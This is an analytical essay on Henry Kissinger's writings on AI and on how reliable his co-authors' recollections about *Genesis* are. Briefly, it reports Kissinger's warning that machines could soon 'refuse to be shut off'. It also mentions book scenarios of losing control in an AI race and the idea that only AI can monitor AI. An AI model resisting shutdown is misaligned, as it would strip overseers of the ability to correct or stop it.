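# What Eric Schmidt and other co-authors say about Henry Kissinger's last work on AI

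## Kissinger's own public record on AI, and the people who later described it

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and he negotiated the 1972 SALT agreement, the first to cap American and Soviet nuclear weapons. He took up artificial intelligence in his nineties because he saw it as another technology that great powers were building faster than they could think about it. He also thought it might change how people reason as well as how they fight.

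Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100, while still working on a book about AI. It came out on 19 November 2024 as *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, under his name and those of Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, two former technology executives. Since his death, Mundie, Schmidt and a few others who worked with him have described what he believed and feared about AI. Anyone can check their accounts against the fairly large public record Kissinger left.

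### What Kissinger wrote and said, 2018 to May 2023

Kissinger's first long statement on AI was *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay published under his name alone in The Atlantic in June 2018. He compared AI with the printing press, which had spread the insights of philosophers, whereas AI was "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He worried that a machine, lacking the context people bring to an instruction, would do something nobody intended. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that produced racist abuse. He also thought AI could change people even when it worked as intended. People had played the board game Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, and a program that plays only to win changes the game's purpose. He expected AI to reach correct answers by methods unlike human reasoning without being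 able to explain how, which could leave whole societies unable to interpret their world.

Kissinger hardly mentioned weapons in the essay. He brought up security mainly to complain that governments studied AI's uses for security and intelligence but neglected its effect on the human condition. He asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

In April 2019, in the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope*, he still called himself "a newcomer" to the field, and said that it was too late to abolish AI and that people could only deal with its particular dangers. He first brought nuclear strategy into his published writing on AI later that year, in *The Metamorphosis*, also in The Atlantic, which he wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Metamorphosis* argues that nuclear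 agreements worked because each side disclosed and monitored its weapons. If AI systems develop weapons and tactics in secret simulations, it argues, an adversary's ignorance of them becomes an advantage, and a government that discloses them in arms talks gives that advantage away. Each side therefore has a reason to hide what it has, and fear of the unknown may tempt the other to strike first.

In his solo essay the year before, Kissinger had distinguished AI from ordinary automation on the ground that AI "establishes its own objectives". That is hard to reconcile with the joint article, in which the three authors wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". The obvious guess is that his technical colleagues corrected him, but the article does not show who wrote what. The three said they differed in how optimistic they were about AI, but did not say who was more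 optimistic.

In November 2019 Kissinger spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired. According to Gizmodo, he complained that AI developers did not think hard enough about the implications of their creations.

The same three authors published *The Age of AI* in 2021. In a review, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) found the book fascinating and took its warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy that human reason has had since the Enlightenment. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal, makes the same claim. In one of its examples, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess without human games to copy and found strategies that people had not used. In another, MIT researchers used an AI system to search a huge number of compounds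 and found halicin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria in ways they had not explored before. The article argues for a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it, and repeats the call for a commission.

The interviews around the book are better evidence of Kissinger's own views than the book is, because he speaks for himself in them. In TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* he said that Galileo had a prevailing philosophy to test his thinking against, and that today's technologists have none and so "can run wild". He had also begun to talk about war in some detail, saying that an AI weapon ordered to hit one target might select another that fits the criteria better, and that nobody had tested what happens when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. This reminded him of the mobilisation plans of 1914, which were so tightly coordinated that governments could not stop them once they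 had started.

Late in 2021 Kissinger and Schmidt gave the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* as an interview. Kissinger recommended a national group of leading people to study the uncertainties, an effort by companies to examine the implications of what their AI discovers, and a dialogue with China. He granted that such a dialogue would be harder than nuclear talks, because nuclear weapons were large and "could be counted". He also spoke of "entities that think autonomously towards goals that you cannot predict", so any correction his colleagues had made on that point in 2019 had not changed his view. His "deepest concern in this field" was that AI would make knowledge so easy to get that people would hand over the final, conceptual thinking as well, and lose the habit of grappling with a problem for years. He said he did not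 know how to prevent it.

By November 2022 Kissinger's emphasis had moved further towards war. He told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that without limits on AI the great powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe", the columnist David Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. According to Ignatius, Kissinger wanted President Biden to raise the subject with Xi Jinping. Kissinger wanted the two leaders to agree first not to fight a high-tech war against each other, and then to create small institutions to warn them of the dangers. Others later called this idea AI arms limitation talks, meaning negotiations between the United States and China to restrain military or otherwise dangerous uses of AI, on the model of nuclear arms control.

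Three months later, in February 2023, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher returned to philosophy with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in the Wall Street Journal. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced by steps that anyone could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. ChatGPT distils an enormous amount of text into an answer but leaves out the steps, so people may come to know more while understanding less. They expected readers to trust such answers too much. To show why this is unwise, they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were made up.

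To mark Kissinger's hundredth birthday, CBS (2023) broadcast his interview with the journalist Ted Koppel on 7 May 2023. Kissinger said he was now trying to do "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons", as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, and finished the sentence by saying that he wanted "to call attention to the importance of the impact of this evolution". Co-authors and journalists have emphasised this comparison, which is between two campaigns of warning. When Koppel asked about an AI arms race, Kissinger said it would be different, because in earlier races one could develop plausible theories of how to prevail. In a longer extract from the broadcast, which the blogger WNU Editor (2023) posted as *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, he also gave a reason for alarm that has no close nuclear parallel.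 He said that leaders who rely on a machine's advice in wartime "cannot double-check it", because they cannot review everything the machine has learned.

*A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), The Economist's transcript of talks in late April, gives a clearer account of what he thought he had done about nuclear weapons. The magazine published it ten days after the CBS broadcast. He said he entered government still leaning towards stability through strategic superiority, but in office came to value arms control as a way for two adversaries to learn about each other's capabilities and thinking, and then to set limits that each could defend at home. He had no faith in early nuclear disarmament, and he called the idea of abolishing AI an illusion too. For AI he proposed "baby steps", in which each side would show the other some material about its new capabilities. The 2019 article had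 described more or less this kind of disclosure as against each side's interest, and he did not explain how to overcome that problem.

Kissinger made his most alarming statements in the same conversation. He said that machines could soon "refuse to be shut off" and that AI would become more and more dangerous within five years when combined with other factors. Bove (2023), in a Fortune report on the conversation, quoted him as saying that machines might come to "impose global pestilence". On the refusal to shut down, Kissinger was repeating what he said many "genius scientists" believed, and he said they knew more than he did.

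Kissinger was open throughout about relying on other people to explain the technology. In 2021 he told TIME that he had studied war and history most of his life and AI for only four years, and in the same answer he called AlphaZero "the Deep Think computer". His views on strategy and history were his own, but some of the people who explained AI to him are now the sources for what he thought about it.

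### The witnesses

Eric Schmidt knew Kissinger longest in connection with AI. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then executive chairman of Google and its parent company until 2017. He urged Kissinger to attend his first lecture on AI, helped to organise the discussions that followed, and co-wrote both books. He is also an investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and has firm policy views. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that the United States should build general intelligence before any rival, and that he had ridiculed Europe's draft AI regulation. Kissinger did not entirely agree with him. After Schmidt had described the race with China, Kissinger remarked that "a mere technological edge is not in itself decisive" for people who cannot explain its use. Some caution is therefore warranted when Schmidt attributes to Kissinger a view that matches his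 own politics.

Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, joined Kissinger and Schmidt when they wanted to put their discussions on paper. He co-wrote *The Age of AI* and the joint articles of 2019, 2021 and 2023, but not *Genesis*. He therefore has less reason than its co-authors to promote that book, but he can also say less about how it came about.

By contrast, Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former head of research, co-wrote *Genesis* but none of the earlier publications. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a launch for the book. Its *Book Launch* (2024) described him as president of his own firm and an adviser to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He therefore had a book to sell and a connection to a company whose products the book discusses. His memories are also the hardest to test, since no joint text from Kissinger's lifetime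 has Mundie's name on it.

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. He knows Kissinger's earlier career far better than the technologists do and can say how the AI work fits into it. But his own standing is tied to Kissinger's, and a biographer has some incentive to find coherence in his subject's life. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control* with Kissinger for Foreign Affairs in the last months of Kissinger's life. Allison's stake is mainly in his years-long warning about the danger of war between the United States and China, which Kissinger's agreement makes more credible.

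### What a recollection is worth

Kissinger did much of his thinking about AI in conversation, and he co-wrote most of the articles he published on it. Only people who were present can say which ideas he brought, which he resisted and when he changed his mind. Schmidt or Huttenlocher could say, for instance, which of the three was the pessimist in 2019. Such recollections are first-hand evidence of something the published texts don't show, and it would be silly to dismiss them because the speaker liked him.

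Still, they liked him, and this affects even the record from his lifetime. Ted Koppel, who conducted the CBS interview, called Kissinger a friend in an obituary piece, *Ted Koppel on the complicated legacy of Henry Kissinger*. The blog Outside the Beltway had already described that interview as "softball" in *Chotiner Eviscerates Koppel on Kissinger*. Kissinger shared a Nobel Peace Prize and also drew bitter condemnation over human rights. Ending his story with his warnings about AI is kinder than returning to Vietnam and Cambodia, and he too had an interest in that ending. GZERO Media's remembrance, *Henry Kissinger*, described every moment with him as a negotiation, "Including his legacy."

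The commercial interests are harder to weigh. An investor in one AI company and an adviser to another both stand to gain if the public believes that a famous statesman thought AI was momentous and impossible to stop. But Kissinger did think so, and said it repeatedly from 2019 onwards, so recollections of this view are credible but add little. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Schmidt, for example, gained nothing by telling the Council on Foreign Relations that Kissinger did not want computer scientists "like me" to be solely in charge of AI.

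Kissinger was sitting beside Schmidt on that occasion, by video link. When Schmidt offered halicin to the audience as an example of the good AI can do, Kissinger broke in: "But they didn't know why." What interested him was that the researchers had a drug that worked but couldn't explain how the machine had picked it out. Schmidt's version was accurate but left this out. Later in the hour Schmidt credited "Dr. Kissinger and his colleagues" with developing, in the 1950s, the doctrines that have kept the world safe from nuclear war, and nobody objected. Kissinger's own account, in TIME, was that professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on Saturday afternoons while he was a graduate student, and that "they came up with the arms-control idea". Now that Kissinger is dead, readers can catch a slip of that kind only by checking a written record, and no such record exists for most of his private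 conversations about AI.

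## How Kissinger learned about AI and worked on it: the spoken recollections

Schmidt and Mundie have told most of the stories about how Kissinger worked on AI, usually on stage or in interviews, and often while promoting *Genesis*. Kissinger had told some of the same stories, so a few can be checked against his own accounts.

### The first meeting with Schmidt

On 20 November 2024, the day after *Genesis* came out, Schmidt told an audience at Princeton how he had met Kissinger. According to *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI* (Bonette, 2024), they met at a conference about 15 years before the talk, and Kissinger asked how to remove unfavourable results about himself from Google. Schmidt invited him to visit the company, where Kissinger told employees that Google was a threat to modern civilisation. Schmidt said everyone at Google loved it.

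A few weeks later Schmidt told the story again at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a national-security think tank that he chairs. In SCSP's transcript, *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, the conference is Bilderberg, a private annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. This time Kissinger asks how Google works and "why are the results so bad". He dislikes the explanation, so Schmidt invites him to Google, in 2008. This could be the same question told without the vanity, since "bad" may have meant bad for Kissinger. In a 2021 Newsweek interview with both men, Schmidt had given another version, in which Kissinger's first words to him were that Google was going to "destroy the world", so it is unclear what Kissinger said first.

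The speech at Google is better supported, because Kissinger described it too. The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025) quotes him telling the 2019 conference of Schmidt's AI commission that he had opened the speech by calling Google "a threat to civilization as I understand it". In 2021 he explained the remark to TIME, saying he did not want one company to have a monopoly on supplying information, especially if it could adjust that information to what the public wanted or found plausible. "That was all I knew at the time," he said. He added that seeing how Google chose its results had not removed the fear.

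So the speech was about search engines. Schmidt told SCSP that the story shows Kissinger foreseeing the effects of social media and AI, but that interpretation relies heavily on hindsight. Schmidt remembered Kissinger speaking to the entire company, whereas Kissinger remembered being invited to meet Schmidt's "algorithmic group". Kissinger may have done both.

Schmidt also dates the start of the friendship earlier almost every time he talks about it. In 2021 he said they had met "a decade ago or so", which would be about 2011. The Princeton version implies about 2009, and in the SCSP version Kissinger visited Google in 2008. At Harvard in December 2025, Schmidt dated one of Kissinger's remarks to 20 years before, or about 2005. Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, a summary of the Harvard event, places their first encounter in Kissinger's eighties, which fits any of these dates.

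Kissinger confirmed in 2019 that Schmidt was one of his best friends. An error of a few years hardly matters for the friendship, but it does for the remark about AI. As The Sociable reported it, Kissinger said that people who do not understand something either make it a new religion or take up arms, and he asked which they would do with AI. Schmidt said he hoped for the religion, because he would benefit. The question sounds like Kissinger, but by Kissinger's own account he did not start thinking about AI until about ten years after the date Schmidt gave. Either the conversation took place much later or it was originally about something else.

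### The talk at Bilderberg: 2015 or 2016?

According to TIME, the lecture that Schmidt persuaded Kissinger to attend took place at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting. Fortune (2023) gave the same year but took it from TIME, so it is not an independent source. Kissinger came close to confirming the year in the Newsweek interview of November 2021. He said he had almost skipped the session but Schmidt had persuaded him to stay, and added that "that was five years ago".

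Kissinger's 2018 essay in The Atlantic points to 2015 instead. He wrote that he had heard the talk "three years ago", at a conference on transatlantic issues. The speaker described a computer program that "would soon challenge international champions in the game Go". AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that Kissinger went on to name, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The 2016 Bilderberg meeting took place that June, so a speaker there is unlikely to have described a match against a champion as still to come.

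The 2016 date could still be right if the speaker meant AlphaGo's next big match, against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. But then "three years ago" would be wrong, and the speaker would have skipped the most famous result in the field.

What is public about the 2015 meeting fits the essay well:

- It ran from 11 to 14 June in Telfs, Austria, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015).
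- The Washington Times (2015) found artificial intelligence on the agenda that the organisers had posted, and named Kissinger among the reported attendees.
- Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it’s Bilderberg time* listed both Kissinger and Schmidt.
- Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About This Year’s Bilderberg Meeting* quoted a Guardian report that a Google DeepMind vice-president would attend, and would presumably help lead the AI session.

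DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo until January 2016, so probably only an insider could have described it in June 2015. The year 2015 is very likely right, though none of this proves who gave the talk.

The mistake dates from Kissinger's lifetime, and he seems to have made it himself, probably by rounding to "five years ago." To his credit, the correct year means he was interested in AI before AlphaGo's victory made it front-page news. The mistake also suggests caution about other dates, since Kissinger was off by a year about something that had happened six years before, and Schmidt is now dating conversations from 15 or 20 years ago.

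The accounts also differ on Schmidt's role. In the 2018 essay, Kissinger stays because of the presentation's opening, and Schmidt does not appear. In the 2021 versions, Schmidt persuades him to stay. Both can be true, but Schmidt probably did more than either version suggests. According to the Guardian report, he sat on Bilderberg's steering committee in 2015. Mundie, another of Kissinger's future co-authors, recalled in an interview for Top Traders Unplugged's *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human* (2026) that he and Schmidt had worked together on the meeting's programme, including the AI session where Kissinger first heard the subject discussed, by chance.

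### Seminars, then Sunday afternoons

Mundie said that Kissinger was "not a technologist at all" and spent a year or more learning about AI. He learned mainly through conversation. In 2018 Kissinger wrote that he had organised informal dialogues with the help of acquaintances in technology and the humanities. In 2021, however, he credited Schmidt, telling TIME that Schmidt "set up little seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks" and took part in them. Kissinger had also acknowledged in 2019 that Schmidt introduced him to many AI researchers.

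The format looks a lot like the professors' Saturday meetings that Kissinger remembered from the early nuclear age. He told TIME that AI needed the same thing, "a number of little groups that ask questions". He said his own group only argued at first. He and Schmidt later invited Huttenlocher, who was "technically so competent", to help with the writing.

Huttenlocher does not appear to have published a tribute since Kissinger's death, so his recollections come from interviews and talks promoting *The Age of AI*. In MIT's *Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*, he makes the collaboration sound less planned than Kissinger does. He got to know Schmidt because Cornell Tech, the graduate school he was then setting up in New York, rented space in a Google building. They talked, and sometimes argued, about the promise and dangers of AI, while Schmidt was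 separately talking with Kissinger. The three then came together "by happenstance", which led to their 2019 article and eventually the book. Huttenlocher may not have known that the other two had chosen him for a purpose, or Kissinger may have made the story neater in retelling it.

Kissinger and Huttenlocher do agree that the three co-authors met every Sunday to discuss the book. Kissinger said they met in the afternoons for a year, and Huttenlocher told Newsweek that they met during the pandemic for "two, three, sometimes four hours". If they rarely missed a week, they spent roughly 100 to 200 hours in discussion, when Kissinger was about 97. These accounts are good evidence that he did more than lend his name to the book, and both were given while all three could still contradict each other.

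The recollections contain much less about how the authors argued over drafts. The best glimpse is from Schmidt's Princeton talk, where he said Kissinger would answer his optimistic statements by saying that "everything you're saying is inconsistent with any historical record", as quoted in Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation*. Schmidt told the story at his own expense, right after admitting that the people who invented social media never expected it to threaten democracy.

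In an interview with Thoman (2024), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI*, Schmidt said that he and his two *Genesis* co-authors all disagreed about whether humanity would survive, and that he was more optimistic than Kissinger. This probably helps identify the optimist in 2019, though Huttenlocher's position is still unclear.

Schmidt gave SCSP an example of what he misses about his conversations with Kissinger. Before his death, Kissinger was extremely worried that Russia might lose the war in Ukraine. He thought Russia was fragile and that defeat could set off civil wars in its outlying regions. "I'm just saying what he believed," Schmidt added. His distance from the view makes his account of it more convincing. The example also shows how Kissinger contributed to discussions with technologists, by asking what would happen after the outcome everybody wanted.

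At the Nixon Library in March 2025, Schmidt went further and said, according to the Nixon Foundation, that until Kissinger took up the subject "none of us were talking about the impact of this [AI] on governance ...". This is wrong as a claim about the whole field. Mundie told Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025) that building AI that would be good for humanity was one of OpenAI's founding ideas, and OpenAI was founded in 2015, more than two years before Kissinger's first essay. The claim is easier to believe, though less flattering to them, if "us" meant Schmidt and the executives around him.

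A weakness of this way of learning was that Schmidt chose many of the teachers. In 2021, The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* criticized the two men's joint appearance as a "strange amalgam of Schmidt's techno-enthusiasm and Kissinger's central European gloom" in which they mostly took the claims of AI's promoters as fact. The promoters turned out to be closer to the truth about what the technology could do than this criticism suggested. The criticism is stronger on policy, because someone who learns a field largely through one executive's contacts may come to see that executive's options as the only ones. Kissinger did resist on some points, though, and he had called Google a threat before the lessons began.

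Schmidt also helped Kissinger with more ordinary technology, including his first iPad and first selfie, according to *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026). In the article, Schmidt called Kissinger "my best friend and mentor" and said he worked every day well past the age of 100. "Well past" is an overstatement, since Kissinger died six months after his hundredth birthday.

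### Two stories of how *Genesis* began

Schmidt and Mundie disagree about how the second book, *Genesis*, came about. Schmidt told SCSP that *The Age of AI* had come out before ChatGPT, and "so we thought we should update it". In his account, *Genesis* is the sequel, written by a team that already existed.

Mundie told Top Traders Unplugged that he had known Kissinger for about 26 years, longer than Schmidt had. Kissinger asked him to edit *The Age of AI* when it was nearly finished. In one of their fortnightly conversations, Mundie told Kissinger that the book explained the benefits and risks of AI but did not tell people what to do about them. They began to discuss Mundie's ideas, and one day Kissinger said it was time for the two of them to write a book. In Mundie's account, Schmidt was interested in adding things that the first book had left out.

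Schmidt and Mundie each place themselves at the start of the work on *Genesis*, and event publicity presented the book as the speaker's. CSIS advertised its event with Mundie as about "a book Mr. Mundie authored with Henry Kissinger", while Princeton, in its account of its own event, described *Genesis* as Schmidt's new book. Both stories may be true. Kissinger could have been talking to Mundie about solutions while Schmidt was thinking about an update, and in February 2023 Kissinger was still publishing on ChatGPT with Schmidt and Huttenlocher. Mundie's story is more detailed, but it rests on conversations that only he and Kissinger took part in.

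Mundie told Marketplace that he began working with OpenAI on long-term policy questions about six years earlier, which would be around 2019. He and a few people there concluded that humans could not keep advanced AI aligned with human interests over the long run without using another AI. He then spent about four years of his own time on what he called an "architecture" of control, covering law, diplomacy and non-proliferation as well as technology. He said he took such a broad view partly because of his conversations with Kissinger, and that the proposals in *Genesis* come largely from this work.

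Mundie is claiming credit here, which is a reason to doubt his account somewhat. But telling potential readers that some of the main ideas in Kissinger's last book came from Mundie does not help to sell it. In an interview with Salvi (2024), *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*, Mundie more conventionally credited Kissinger with showing him that AI was a human problem as well as a technical one, and repeated a question Kissinger often asked, "Where are the philosophers?" That fits what Kissinger had been writing since 2018, so there is little reason to doubt it.

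Neither origin story accounts for Eleanor Runde's part in the book. *Genesis* (2024) credits Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt "with Eleanor Runde" on its title page, wording that usually means a substantial share of the research or writing.

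## How Genesis was finished, and which parts can be called Kissinger's

Kissinger died before *Genesis* was finished, so at least some of it is other people's work. Its opening pages give the best account of how they finished it and the only detailed argument about which parts are his.

### The memorial note

In a note headed "In Memoriam", near the front of *Genesis*, Mundie and Schmidt write that Kissinger worked on the book, his twenty-second, until the end of his life. They met with him often in his last year, and he stressed how urgently the public needed to hear about the subject. They were among the last people to speak with him. They completed the book in his name and at his request, and tried to preserve both his original thinking and the sound of his voice. The Washington Times (2024), which had an advance copy, described Kissinger's "dying request to finish the manuscript".

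Only Kissinger's two co-authors can confirm the request, and they benefit from it because it lets them publish under a famous man's name. But they gained nothing by admitting that the book was incomplete when he died, so that part of their account is probably true. A review in The Spectator (2025) instead said that Kissinger died "soon after completing this book". The note is better evidence because the people who wrote it finished the book themselves.

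The note, which Kirkus Reviews called a "worshipful tribute", is less reliable about Kissinger's place in history. It describes him as the main architect of the mid-century effort to save humanity from nuclear catastrophe, but in the CBS interview that Fortune reported, Kissinger claimed only to have called attention to nuclear weapons.

Ferguson also complicates the tribute in his foreword, a few pages before the note. He recalls that in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) Kissinger doubted that arms limits or inspections would prevent the horrors of nuclear war, and looked for ways to fight a limited one. The strategist Thomas Schelling and others questioned whether anyone could keep such a war from escalating, and Kissinger later backed away from his argument.

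### Dates and credits

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023. Ferguson signed the foreword in Oxford in July 2024. The publisher, Little, Brown, announced the book on 14 August, saying it would commemorate the first anniversary of Kissinger's death. It went on sale on 19 November, ten days before the anniversary.

Ferguson quotes from several parts of the book, including its conclusion, so a nearly complete text must have existed by July. Mundie and Schmidt therefore had seven or eight months without Kissinger to get it into that state, long enough for anything from light editing to writing whole chapters. The announcement says only that in his last year Kissinger "continued to grapple" with the subject alongside his co-authors.

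Accounts of Kissinger's role vary. Losey (2025), in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a review that draws on video of Schmidt's talk at the Nixon Library, reports Schmidt as saying that Kissinger led the writing and editing and was meticulous about it. Kirkus quotes a phrase that he "closely mentored" his two collaborators, which could refer to either teaching or writing. Mundie, as already noted, has said that the book's proposals come largely from his own work. These accounts can all be true, since Kissinger could have directed the editing of a text whose ideas were partly Mundie's. Ylli Bajraktari, who interviewed Schmidt for SCSP, said he attended some of the working sessions, though he also works for Schmidt.

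The title page lists the three authors alphabetically and does not explain what Eleanor Runde did for her "with" credit. The publisher's web page omits her from its list of contributors. Daniel S. Smith, in a Times of Israel blog review, credits the book as "Edited by Eleanor Runde", but that is his wording, and "edited by" suggests a smaller role than "with" normally does.

Kissinger's estate shares the copyright with Mundie and Schmidt, while Ferguson holds the copyright in the foreword. This doesn't show how much of the book each co-author wrote, since the estate would presumably have inherited Kissinger's share whether he had drafted most of it or very little.

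### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson begins with Kissinger's career to show that his interest in AI was not a late whim. Kissinger had made his name with a book about a new technology. In January 1968 he wrote a paper for Nelson Rockefeller, then governor of New York, on how computers could help senior officials who had more information in a crisis than they could handle. After his first year as Nixon's national security adviser, he asked for a computer of his own, but the CIA turned him down.

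Ferguson then divides *Genesis* roughly by mood. He sees the two technologists' optimism in the idea of *Homo technicus*, a human who lives in symbiosis with machines, and in the hope that AI could produce "a new base-line of human wealth and well-being". He sees Kissinger's contribution in the recurring warnings, including that humanity's survival is at stake and that an AI without proper controls might accumulate knowledge for destructive ends. Another warning is about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Genesis* predicts that this race will create a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe.

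He supports this attribution by connecting the warnings with Kissinger's solo essay of 2018 and by pointing to the book's conclusion, where he finds Kissinger's hand unmistakable. According to the passage he quotes, people will split over AI, with some regarding restraint as an anchor in a storm and others as a bridle. The fearful will slow their own development and sabotage other people's, while the confident will hide what they have and speed up in secret. The passage ends with doubt about whether humanity will survive the crises that follow.

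### How well the warnings match

*Genesis* repeats a worry that Kissinger had raised in his 2018 essay. Ferguson quotes a passage on whether AI, by reaching correct conclusions through methods people cannot follow, might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". In the Czech edition he seems to introduce it as a quotation from the essay, but Publishers Weekly quotes the line from *Genesis*, so he is probably quoting the book alongside the essay.

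The two texts also draw similar historical comparisons. In his 2018 essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger asked whether human history might "go the way of the Incas", who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. One chapter of *Genesis* opens with the Aztecs, who seem to have mistaken the conquistadors for gods, took their advice and lost their empire to them, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). The texts share a similar sense of urgency, and Kissinger ended the essay by warning that without an early start "we shall discover that we started too late" (extract in Boing Boing, 2018).

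These matches suggest where the ideas came from, but not who wrote the sentences. Schmidt had been publishing versions of the same ideas with Kissinger since 2019, and Mundie had edited *The Age of AI*. Both men also say they were trying to keep Kissinger's voice. If they succeeded, even a biographer like Ferguson could not tell from the style who wrote the text.

The 2018 essay hardly mentions weapons, so it is also little help with the arms race. The prediction about hiding capabilities and speeding up in secret is closer to the argument about secrecy in *The Metamorphosis*, the 2019 article by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher. So the passage that Ferguson most confidently attributes to Kissinger develops an argument that Schmidt had put his name to five years earlier.

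Schmidt also has grave fears of his own. On PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), he worried about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and people becoming "the dog to their computers". He described to Thoman a system told to learn everything, which improves itself faster than people can follow. He thought only another AI could watch it, which is close to Mundie's view of alignment.

Ferguson lists six scenarios from the book and says that Kissinger sincerely feared them and others like them. The table pairs each scenario with the closest statement by one of the authors.

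| Scenario in *Genesis* | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Many rivals race out of fear of one another, and humanity loses control | Kissinger's remark in 2022 about "a mad race for some catastrophe" |
| One winner dominates everybody else, with nothing to check it | Schmidt on PBS: the first to build superintelligence might hold a monopoly for decades |
| Several superior intelligences emerge instead of one | No clear match outside the book, where the authors jointly call it their expectation |
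| The companies that own AI gain total power | Kissinger's fear, from his first visit to Google, of one company monopolising information |
| AI matters most in religious structures, rather than national ones | Kissinger's question to Schmidt about whether people would make AI a religion |
| Open-source release gives small groups weaker but still considerable AI | Schmidt's warnings to SCSP and Thoman about proliferation |

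Most of the evidence for the religious scenario comes from Schmidt, but he has told more than one story that supports it. By Losey's account, Schmidt said at the Nixon Library that Kissinger had tried out a model with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. The answer astonished Kissinger. He seems to have been preoccupied with the subject, which is not an obvious preoccupation for an engineer.

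The open-source scenario looks much more like Schmidt's than Kissinger's. In late 2024 Schmidt was talking about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and he worried that users could remove their safeguards. Kissinger hardly mentions the subject in the essays and interviews he left. He may well have shared the fear once Schmidt had explained it to him, but in that case it would have come from Schmidt.

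### Where the division by mood breaks down

The chapter on security, where one would most expect to find Kissinger's influence, contains the proposal that fits his public statements worst. In the extracts that Losey reprints, Genesis says that "some of the risks of AI can be managed successfully only by AI itself" and suggests that AI systems might maintain a balance among nations better than people can. It compares such a system to a mediator in a bitter divorce. In his CBS interview, however, Kissinger was alarmed by leaders' reliance on machines in wartime. The proposal is much closer to what Mundie says he had worked out with people at OpenAI.

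Kissinger may have come to agree. Losey takes "we believe" in these passages as a sign that the three men had discussed the matter at length and agreed. That is possible, but the two surviving authors would also have written "we" even if they had written the passages without him.

The case for attributing parts of *Genesis* to Kissinger is stronger for the philosophical passages. Schmidt said that Kissinger had been thinking about the nature of reality "since before we were born", as Michigan Public reported, and one chapter is titled "Reality". The book also calls for a definition of human dignity, so that people can judge whether an AI might ever possess it. Kissinger wrote his 1950 undergraduate thesis on Spengler, Toynbee and Kant, and Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Both clues are better evidence than an impression of tone, because Schmidt was crediting someone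 other than himself and the thesis is decades older than any of these collaborations.

Ferguson's division is probably about right as a description of the men's temperaments. Schmidt has said he was more optimistic than Kissinger, and when the PBS interviewer, Walter Isaacson, questioned the book's confidence that people can give machines human goodness, Schmidt defended it without hesitation. But their temperaments don't reliably show who wrote a given page. In the memorial note, Mundie and Schmidt describe Kissinger as combining pessimism of the intellect with optimism of the will, a formula they credit to the French writer Romain Rolland. If they are right, some of the hope in the book could be his too.

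The book's short conclusion shows how difficult it is to tell which parts are Kissinger's. Ferguson hears him in its dark passage about sabotage and secrecy. Losey associates the end of Kissinger's life with the final paragraphs, where the authors reject the idea of "humanity's final act" and look ahead with "sober optimism". Each seems to have recognised Kissinger in the part he agreed with. Losey says he shares Kissinger's hope. Ferguson had been making the nuclear comparison himself since April 2023, when he described in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023), later reprinted in a journal, how the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear research under international control. He has stayed alarmed. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

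Drafts, notes or recordings from 2023 could settle much of this, but nobody has published any.

### What the reviewers noticed

Publishers Weekly complained that the predictions in Genesis careen "between the dystopian and utopian". This could be because a pessimist and two optimists never fully merged their drafts, but Schmidt alone also went from faster cures and universal tutors to cyberattacks and tension between states within one answer on PBS.

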